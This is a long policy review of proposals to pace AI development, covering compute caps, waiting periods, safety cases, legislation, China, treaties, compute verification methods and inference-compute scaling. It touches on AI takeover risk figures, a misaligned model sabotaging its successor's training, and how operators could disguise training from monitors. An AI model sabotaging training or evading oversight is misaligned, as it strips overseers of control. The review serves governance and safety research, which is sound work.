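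In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes three layers of regulation. The first is a hard cap on the computing operations each company can use for research and development in a year, including failed runs. The second is a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. The third is a separate cap on single training runs, so that a company can't put its whole allowance into one model. A company could earn a higher research cap by showing that it could manage faster progress safely. Without rules on related companies, a company could get around the cap by splitting in two.

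He prefers gradual limits because a short pause may achieve little. During a six-month ban on large training runs, chips and algorithms would keep improving, so developers could make unusually large advances as soon as the ban ended. He calls this build-up an overhang. If the pause ends before AI becomes dangerous, society may get no extra time when preparation would help most. A slowly rising cap lets developers use some of the improvements along the way, and it can still be in place when AI becomes dangerous.

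Estimates of how much a limit would slow AI depend on how much progress comes from compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute. It tracks AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that doubled every four months would double every eight. The model assumes that AI can't set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone, though many supporters of a limit fear that it could.

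In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a longer-lasting system.

When OpenAI restricted Astra, most of the GPUs went to other models. A cap on all capabilities research would at least avoid that problem, but it would have to distinguish capabilities research from other work. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit they have no precise definition.

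### Other ways to set the pace

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, attributes the popularity of limits on compute to their being easy to measure and agree to, but he thinks companies could game them fairly easily. He would prepare three kinds of rule and use them in sequence: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a developer must meet before it continues, and limits on how much progress it can make at a time. The main options have different weak points:

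| Limit | What an auditor checks | How a company could game it | When it slows progress most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | Compute used for customers and published safety research | Buy back training data from customers | Early, before the fleet grows |
| Absolute research cap | Total compute spent on capabilities | Split the company or relabel research | Later, when the company would otherwise have used far more |
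| Conditional reallocation | Whether automated research has passed a danger threshold | Stay just below the threshold | Only after the threshold |
| Waiting period | Age of the models that help with research | Upgrade in steps too small to count | When AI does most of the research |
| Perplexity limit | How well a model predicts text | Improve the model in ways the measure misses | When models reach the limit |
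| Safety case | The developer's argument that its model is safe | Put pressure on the assessors | When the assessors reject the argument |

IFP's version of pacing is conditional. Fist and colleagues would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. If a company passed a threshold for such research, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers, developing new applications, or making further automation safer. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could accept such a rule, since it would have little effect if they were right. But Fist and colleagues leave the thresholds to future analysis, and progress could be very fast by the time a company reached one.

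### Waiting before a model builds its successor

Amodei's November essay proposed that a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

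A waiting period slows research much more when AI does most of the work than when people do. Suppose it takes six months to build each generation of models, and each generation has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next. The wait lengthens the cycle from about six months to nine. If AI cuts the building time to two weeks, the same wait lengthens the cycle from 14 days to 104, more than seven times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait.

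Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept it up throughout. These are all medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's rule covers only significantly more capable models.

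The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of nine months, and Westover suggests six. With either, the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give society more warning. A long wait would also reduce the risk that a misaligned model sabotages the training of its successor.

Enforcing a waiting period may require much of the same information as enforcing a compute cap. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that a company could use unmonitored chips to break the rule. An auditor would need to know how the company was using all of its compute, as well as which models its researchers said they were using.

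### Limits on the model itself

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree to limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Developers would not go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea but Pachocki gave no starting level or date.

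Perplexity is easy to measure, and a limit on it would apply however a company divides its compute. But perplexity mainly reflects what a model learned in pretraining, so a company could obey the limit and still use reinforcement learning to build a far more capable system, as OpenAI did with o1. Pachocki's proposal includes unspecified "other measurements", which would have to cover gains from reinforcement learning.

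A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. Under a rule based on safety cases, a company would have to convince outside assessors before it could continue. In August, the AI Futures Project called something like this its best guess at the ideal system. Assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. A company could then earn permission to go further by using a safer but less efficient training method, whereas under a compute cap it would get no credit for doing so.

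The group's example of a limit allows each of three companies a 1% risk of AI takeover per month. Over 17 months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.97^17, or about 40%. The group assumes a 75% risk at full speed, so it treats 40% as an improvement, and one that the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. For comparison, American regulators allow a catastrophic failure in an aircraft at most once in a billion flight-hours.

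Westover argues that safety cases would not work now, because nobody knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on contested judgements, under pressure from companies that want approval. Safety cases for releasing a model also overlook some dangers of developing it, such as the theft of research by a hostile state. Westover compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. This is a good argument against relying on safety cases alone, but his stopgaps also require someone to judge the risk when deciding how strict to make them and when to lift them.

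According to Diario TI, Amodei would block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap compute. He would have a qualified federal agency set the thresholds, but gave no values for them.

### Agreements between companies

Developers could adopt any of these limits without a law. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI laws urged frontier developers to coordinate their pace until safety research caught up. Altman and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's first call for pacing, which he made that month.

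Competitors that agree to develop products more slowly may break antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint work between competitors, but the law firm thinks it offers only partial protection. The firm advises companies to involve the government and suggests that Congress may need to create an exemption.

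A company avoids most of this antitrust risk if it acts alone or obeys a law. The risk arises mainly when each company would slow down only if the others promised to do the same. Larsen and Dean want developers to publish audited breakdowns of their compute, which could help because each company could see what its rivals were doing and decide for itself whether to slow down. However, sharing commercial information among competitors can also raise antitrust questions.

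### Amodei's principles and the bills in Congress

Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
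3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. New models go through a waiting period before they help to build their successors.
5. An agency limits capabilities when safety falls behind.

Under the plan, states could set stricter rules, and complying with the law wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both provisions but thinks companies could easily game the risk reports. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it uses in practice. Others consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

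Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The provisions that IFP examined mainly concern information. A developer would have to explain how it reviews risks before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential risk summaries, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. By December, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*, a revised version was competing with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

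Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if Congress passed the act immediately. Pachocki has warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027.

The November elections improved the chances of a bill. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding limits, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better, such as a requirement to secure model weights against theft, which Congress could attach to bills it has to pass anyway.

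### What China would do

The most common objection to an American limit is that China would keep going and take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than it seems, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to copy them, and the real gap might stay the same or grow. Limits on research compute would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect them to eliminate it.

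The size of the cut matters, however. Suppose American and Chinese developers both use half their compute for research now. If American developers cut their share to 5% while Chinese developers changed nothing, the American advantage in research compute would fall from 16-fold to 1.6-fold. At IFP's rate of a little over three months for each doubling, the smaller advantage would eventually amount to a lead of about two months instead of 13. The lead would take time to shrink, since American developers would keep what they had already learned and Chinese developers would have less new American work to copy. But a limit as strict as the AI Futures Project's would remove most of the compute advantage that is supposed to make the limit safe.

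The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. It therefore thinks that slowing American development could gain at most a year or so, and that the United States could end the slowdown early if China came too close.

US politicians may never feel that their lead over China is large enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that many Americans mistake China's ambitions for achievements, and that they would stay anxious even if the gap widened. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's first proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the same proposal an attempt to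 curb China's AI development. Beijing has some reason to see it that way, since Amodei wants to combine pacing with stricter chip controls.

### Caps by treaty

A treaty could remove the fear of losing a race, if each side believed the other was complying. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap on the compute anyone could use to train an AI system, and an international institution to do advanced research under common control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from superintelligent AI, later drafted a much stricter agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and research that leads towards superintelligence. Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take six times that much compute.

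The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause frontier development for a couple of years, then let it resume under joint supervision. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

The group estimates that treaties could gain years or decades, but treaties need stronger guarantees than domestic laws do. A country might build secret data centres, or the agreement might collapse after large amounts of compute had accumulated. Each side could then put all of it into research at once, and progress might be faster than it would have been without a treaty. To discourage this, Plan A includes arrangements for each side to destroy the other's compute if the agreement fails. If the two countries wanted to stop at short notice, before they could develop better inspection methods, they might have to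 switch off most of their GPUs.

### The case against a limit

Slowing AI research would delay any benefits more capable AI could bring, such as new treatments for diseases. Fist and colleagues take this drawback seriously but point out that compute taken from research could serve more customers or run scientific tools such as AlphaFold. They also think a badly prepared government might respond to a crisis with something worse, such as a ban on new data centres, which would restrict useful services along with risky research.

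Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes slowing only the release of new models. The article argues that drug companies can develop dangerous compounds in the laboratory as long as they test a drug before they sell it. But AI models can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face break-in. Delaying a model's release also doesn't stop a company from using it to build the next one.

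Another worry is that established companies would write the rules. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as arguing that rules suited to companies with many lawyers would keep newcomers out. His objection applies more to audits and safety cases than to an absolute cap on research compute, which would restrict the largest companies first and not affect small start-ups. A percentage rule that covered every company would be harder on newcomers, because a start-up without customers couldn't use 70% of its compute to serve them.

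Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't discuss controlling the officials who could switch it off. Similarly, one of IFP's criteria for any new policy is that it shouldn't create a regulator likely to misuse its power. The AI Futures Project thinks compute limits are less open to such misuse, because a government can more easily punish a company it dislikes through a judgement about safety than through a number that applies to everyone. Officials would still have some discretion, though, because they would have to decide which of a company's computing jobs count as research.

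## Can outsiders check how compute is used?

Export licences, compute thresholds, research caps and voluntary pauses all rely on someone being able to check what a company does with its chips. So far, most public information has come from the companies, leaks and outside estimates. A checker may want to establish, in increasing order of difficulty, where the chips are, who is using them, and what they are being used for.

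### Where the chips are

A chip registry would give every AI chip an identity number and track its owner and location from the factory until it is scrapped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor or restrict chips. It describes a registry as practical in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Tracking chips after they are sold is harder because the registry contains only what owners report. To check those reports, inspectors could visit a random sample of sites and compare serial numbers, or they could query the chips directly.

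A server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the area. The owner of a smuggled chip can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is in the right region, while a slow one might only mean that the network is busy. Someone who extracted the key could have another machine reply, so the method also depends on the chip's security.

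Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari cites, estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. That is a small fraction of the $3 billion or more in chips that may have reached China through Malaysia.

Outsiders have to find unregistered chips by other means, such as satellite images, heat and electricity use. These work best for large sites and give only rough numbers. Epoch AI's high estimate for Huawei's Horinger data centre, for example, was almost four times its low one. A cluster of 760 H100s, the limit in November's export rule, would draw less than a megawatt, not counting cooling, so an ordinary factory could hide it.

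### Who is using them

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must. Under these "know-your-customer" rules, a cloud company would confirm who owns and runs a business before renting it large amounts of compute, and ask what the compute was for. In Egan and Heim's version, as Ansari describes it, the company would also total each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

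Cloud companies already have most of the records they would need to check how customers use compute. For billing and fraud detection, they track which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. For example, a customer that bought 5 million chip-hours can't have done a run of 10^26 FLOP there, since that takes about 90 million H100 chip-hours.

But it might have done the rest elsewhere. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open-weight language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory appear as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Cloud companies would have to pool their records to notice the split. Splitting a run makes it harder for the chips to work together, but start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

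Know-your-customer rules are most useful against customers who hide their identity. They reveal little about Google, which owns its chips, or Anthropic, whose suppliers already know who it is. For these companies, a regulator would mainly want to know how the chips are used.

### Telling training from inference

Network traffic offers one clue to whether chips are training a model or running it. During pretraining, each chip processes part of a batch and calculates corrections to the model, which the chips then combine to update it. For the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, a full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 that generated 5 million tokens of text in an hour would send out only about 20 megabytes, at four bytes per token. Chips that share a large model also exchange data during inference, but regular, heavy traffic across a whole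 cluster suggests training.

Electricity use offers another. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and chips in a large run tend to work and pause together, which makes their power draw rise and fall about once a second. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved the problem of recognising workloads when a customer tries to disguise them. Three groups have since tested methods for doing so:

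- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the counters built into Nvidia chips, such as power, temperature and memory use.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables, so they didn't have to trust the operator's readings.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the electricity supply of a whole data centre.

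| | Tested on | Main result | Training detected under the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | 27% in five minutes, 87% over a day |

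The results are encouraging for outside checkers, mainly because disguising a training run slows it down or takes more compute. In Gargiulo and Kulp's simulations, cheaters lost between 28% and 69% of their training speed. In Kimpson and colleagues' small-scale experiment, the most effective disguise required 93% more compute to train a model to the same standard. A company may decide against hiding a frontier run if doing so would nearly double the compute it needs.

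False alarms are a problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misclassified other work as training about 3% of the time, so it would wrongly flag around 300 chips in a cluster of 10,000 that was only serving customers. Inspectors could ignore scattered alarms and look for thousands of chips that seem to be training together. But some ordinary inference, such as a large batch of automated tests, also repeats in a regular pattern and might set off Kimpson and colleagues' detector. Nobody has yet published a test of that detector in a working data centre.

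### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

The three methods look for training that updates a model continually, as pretraining does. Reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating attempts at tasks, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training. It often uses the same software that generates answers for customers (Gholipour et al., 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*). Wu and Liu (2026) describe systems that generate attempts on one set of chips and update the model on another. Power readings from the chips that generate attempts could look much like those from a chatbot service.

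Training still differs from serving customers in that a trainer can line up a whole batch of tasks in advance, whereas customers' requests can arrive at any time. Training also changes the model repeatedly, so the inference chips need new parameters after each update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes watching for changes to the parameters in memory and suggests this could be feasible within three years.

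But even a perfect detector of training wouldn't be enough to enforce a cap on research compute, or a rule that reserves a minimum share of compute for customers. When OpenAI's researchers use a coding agent to design an experiment, the chips do the same kind of work as when a customer uses it to build a website. An auditor would have to check user accounts, payments and project records to find out who asked for the work and why.

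### Logs that a company can't rewrite

Yonadav Shavit has proposed that AI chips keep evidence of what they train. A chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's parameters and record the snapshot's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run. The inspectors would pick some chips at random, rerun part of the training from one snapshot, and check that it led to the next. Because the hashes were recorded during training, the developer couldn't invent a different history afterwards.

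Inspectors wouldn't have to rerun very much. If 1% of a company's records are false, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one (1 − 0.99^300). The sample size needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check inference at any scale.

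The second run has to match the first, though. Computers round numbers, and small changes, such as how many requests a chip handles at once, can alter the rounding. The bit-exact method records enough detail to reproduce the rounding, while *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) accepts differences below a set limit.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting the evidence outside the chips, with devices that hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) adds a sealed environment for audits, so that the company's data never leaves the site. The system could be fitted to existing hardware, but guards and inspectors would have to make sure nobody rewired it.

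One reader of the LessWrong version of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objected that exact reruns require every piece of software in a fleet to behave predictably, and that any update could break this. If so, honest companies would often fail the check. Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error, or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate. Cankaya also writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the monitoring devices still need demonstrations and pilots.

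Logs also cover only the data centres that inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task where countries would need other evidence, such as intelligence and reports from staff.

### What is ready, and what laws assume

Ansari rated each method by how close it was to use in April 2026. Sorted by what a checker wants to know, the main ratings are:

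| | Usable now | Near-term | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Inspections, rough power monitoring, trade data | Chip registries, location checks by software | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| User | Cloud billing records | Know-your-customer checks | – |
| Purpose | Classifying the work of a cooperative operator | Classification that resists disguise | Operation counters on chips, signed training logs |

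These ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and secret work may be further along. Controls that would let several governments jointly approve a training run are still speculative. Ansari cites an estimate that monitoring built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. If chip makers started now, this monitoring would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The AI Futures Project's members expect AI to fully automate software engineering before then.

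Current laws rely on some information that no one can check. The EU's compute threshold works only if developers count and report their training compute accurately, but Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the UK had an independent technical way to verify the figures. Export controls assume that officials can track chips after a sale and find out who is using them. Ansari recommends funding the missing research before passing laws that depend on it.

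The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic, listing the amount of compute, its location, and how it is split between training and inference among the things that countries could verify now or soon. That seems reasonable for a cooperative company. A regulator with access to cloud records could work out roughly how much compute the company rents and whether the company could have exceeded a threshold. The regulator couldn't yet confirm the exact total for a training run, or rule out that chips supposedly serving customers were doing research.

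### People as checkers

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the closest to ready, because they need no new technology. They have not estimated how often such programmes would catch a violation, which would depend on how many people knew about it and how loyal they were. The compute shortage on OpenAI's Superalignment team is an encouraging example, since the public learned of it from people who talked to reporters, not from a meter or an audit.

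A whistleblower risks their job and may know about only one team. Auditors can ask for records from the whole company, though their access is also limited. The most demanding audits that Ansari describes would include inspections at short notice, laboratory tests of sample chips, and continuous monitoring for deception. Nobody can yet carry out such audits in full.

Outside evaluators have been working inside AI companies since autumn 2026, and Amodei's proposed law would require them at every frontier developer. An evaluator with an employee's access could compare the official account of a training run with the job queue and talk to the engineers. These checks could reveal some things that meters miss, such as whether an agent was working for a customer or a researcher. They would be less effective if the company could choose the evaluators, limit what they saw, or dismiss them after an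 unwelcome finding.

### Could anyone confirm Anthropic's delay?

Critics of Anthropic's six-week delay object that no outsider saw the original November date or can confirm the pause.

The original date is harder to check, because a power meter can't show what a company had planned. Anthropic could have left a dated copy of its schedule with an auditor, or published a hash of the schedule and revealed the schedule itself later. It would have had to deposit the copy or publish the hash before deciding on the delay. An embedded evaluator who had seen the November plan could also vouch for it.

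Checking that the run hasn't started should be easier. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so its suppliers can see how many it is using and might notice if a large share of them began working on a single training run. But Anthropic is still doing smaller research, and some of its chips switch between serving customers and training within a day. The suppliers would have to tell one frontier run from many smaller jobs, and they have little commercial reason to publish what they see.

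The best public evidence is Anthropic's October securities filing, which had already mentioned a delay. The filing is stronger evidence than a blog post because US law punishes companies for false statements that matter to investors. It is weaker evidence of the reason for the delay, because investors who lost money could sue over a false date but would find it much harder to show that a company had exaggerated its concern for safety.

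### What checking exposes

Physical signals from chips can help outsiders check how compute is used, but they can also help spies steal information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used such signals to recover a model's design and parameters, and even to reconstruct users' text. Their own probe takes 10 million readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues' meter needs only two a second, taken far from any single chip, so it would probably reveal much less to a spy.

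Ordinary users could also lose privacy. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that identity checks may conflict with privacy laws that differ between countries, and recommends common standards. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which would exempt almost everyone. A cloud company would still have to check smaller customers to some extent, in case several of them were parts of one large project.

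A hostile state could use a chip registry to learn where to steal models or which buildings to attack. Governments could reduce the damage from a leak by keeping the records in separate places, but that would make it harder to notice if someone registered a chip twice or split a training run between several clouds.

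## How much does running compute determine what a deployed system can do?

A complete record of the chips running a model would show how much computation the model does, but not how well it performs. Researchers measure how the two are related by giving the same model different amounts of compute and seeing how much it improves.

A request can use more inference compute in several ways. The model can reason for longer before it answers, and an agent can keep testing and correcting its work. A developer can have the model try the task several times and pick the best result, or split a large job among many copies that work in parallel.

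The gains from repeated attempts shrink as attempts are added. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 19% for two attempts, 57% for eight and 97% for 32. The second attempt adds nine percentage points, but the 32nd adds only 0.4. Repeating doesn't help with a task the model can never solve. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy if a program either runs or crashes and much harder if the task is to give medical advice.

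### Success against token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and the security company Irregular studied whether ordinary hacking tests stop models too early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens per attempt to the maximum of 50 million. Models released since November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than older models, which tended to get stuck.

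The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is 25 points for 25 times the budget, or a little over five points per doubling. To gain another 25 points on the same curve, the model would need 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. Attempts at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so a 1.25-billion-token attempt might cost about $250.

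Part of the reason is that bigger token budgets mostly help with longer tasks, which need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares 78 hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete. In both sets, the fewest tokens any model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. AISI also estimated that the length of hacking task frontier models complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. On average, each doubling of the budget lengthened the task by a little over half.

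A better model can make up for a smaller token budget. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow hacking tests with only 2.5 million tokens.

The gains also depend on the kind of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models five tests from other fields. Each model tried each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was right. The table shows how much scores rose when the budget went from the usual maximum to a larger one. The last column gives the gain per doubling of the budget.

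| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
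| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's total gain looks small mainly because its budget rose by only a third. The FrontierMath result comes from 12 problems and varied a lot between models. HealthBench is the clearest case of compute not helping, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Outside feedback on whether answers are right also helps, as scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 15.5 points with it and 8.3 points without it.

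These curves probably overstate what an ordinary user would get, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models sometimes produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### What a finished task costs

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest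 cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, but its median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The most capable of the three models therefore cost less to run than its predecessor, so an outsider who ranked the two Astra models by the compute they used would have put them in the wrong order.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. A real attack could cost more or fail. Still, $168 is very little for this kind of work. A single H100 running the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example could process the same number of tokens in about 15 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra may be much larger, but even ten times that compute would be a tiny fraction of a large data centre's capacity.

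Researchers disagree about whether progress on long tasks comes partly from heavier spending. Ord, a philosopher who studies the economics of AI, points out that METR's headline results show the best performance it can get from a model, regardless of cost. If an hour's worth of work costs more with each new model, some of the apparent progress may be too expensive to use. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated the cost of METR's runs from token counts and market prices, and compared it with the cost of human workers. It argues that Ord's method greatly overestimates the hourly cost of using AI. The Zero Energy results also suggest that costs are falling, though they cover only one task.

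### Who sets the budget in a product

For most people who use a chatbot, the provider indirectly sets the token budget through the model that answers, how much it reasons by default, and how many requests each subscriber can make.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to partly automate the choice of model in ChatGPT. A router sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned first. It considered the type and complexity of the request, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked the model to think hard, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. Users who reached their limits got smaller versions of the models, so two people who asked the same question on the same day could get answers from different models if one of them had reached the limit.

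The router failed for part of its first day. Sam Altman said the next day that the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also promised to change how the router chose between models and to double the usage limits for ChatGPT Plus subscribers.

The router gave many more people access to reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, Altman said the share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Four months after the launch, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its $5 plan, who then got a fast model unless they selected a reasoning model.

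OpenAI said these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. A source familiar with the decision said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Reasoning models also cost more to run. OpenAI may have had several reasons for the change, but it could give millions of people less compute per question without losing any chips.

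### Claude Code's month on medium effort

Anthropic published a more detailed account of a similar change. Its programming agent, Claude Code, has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting.

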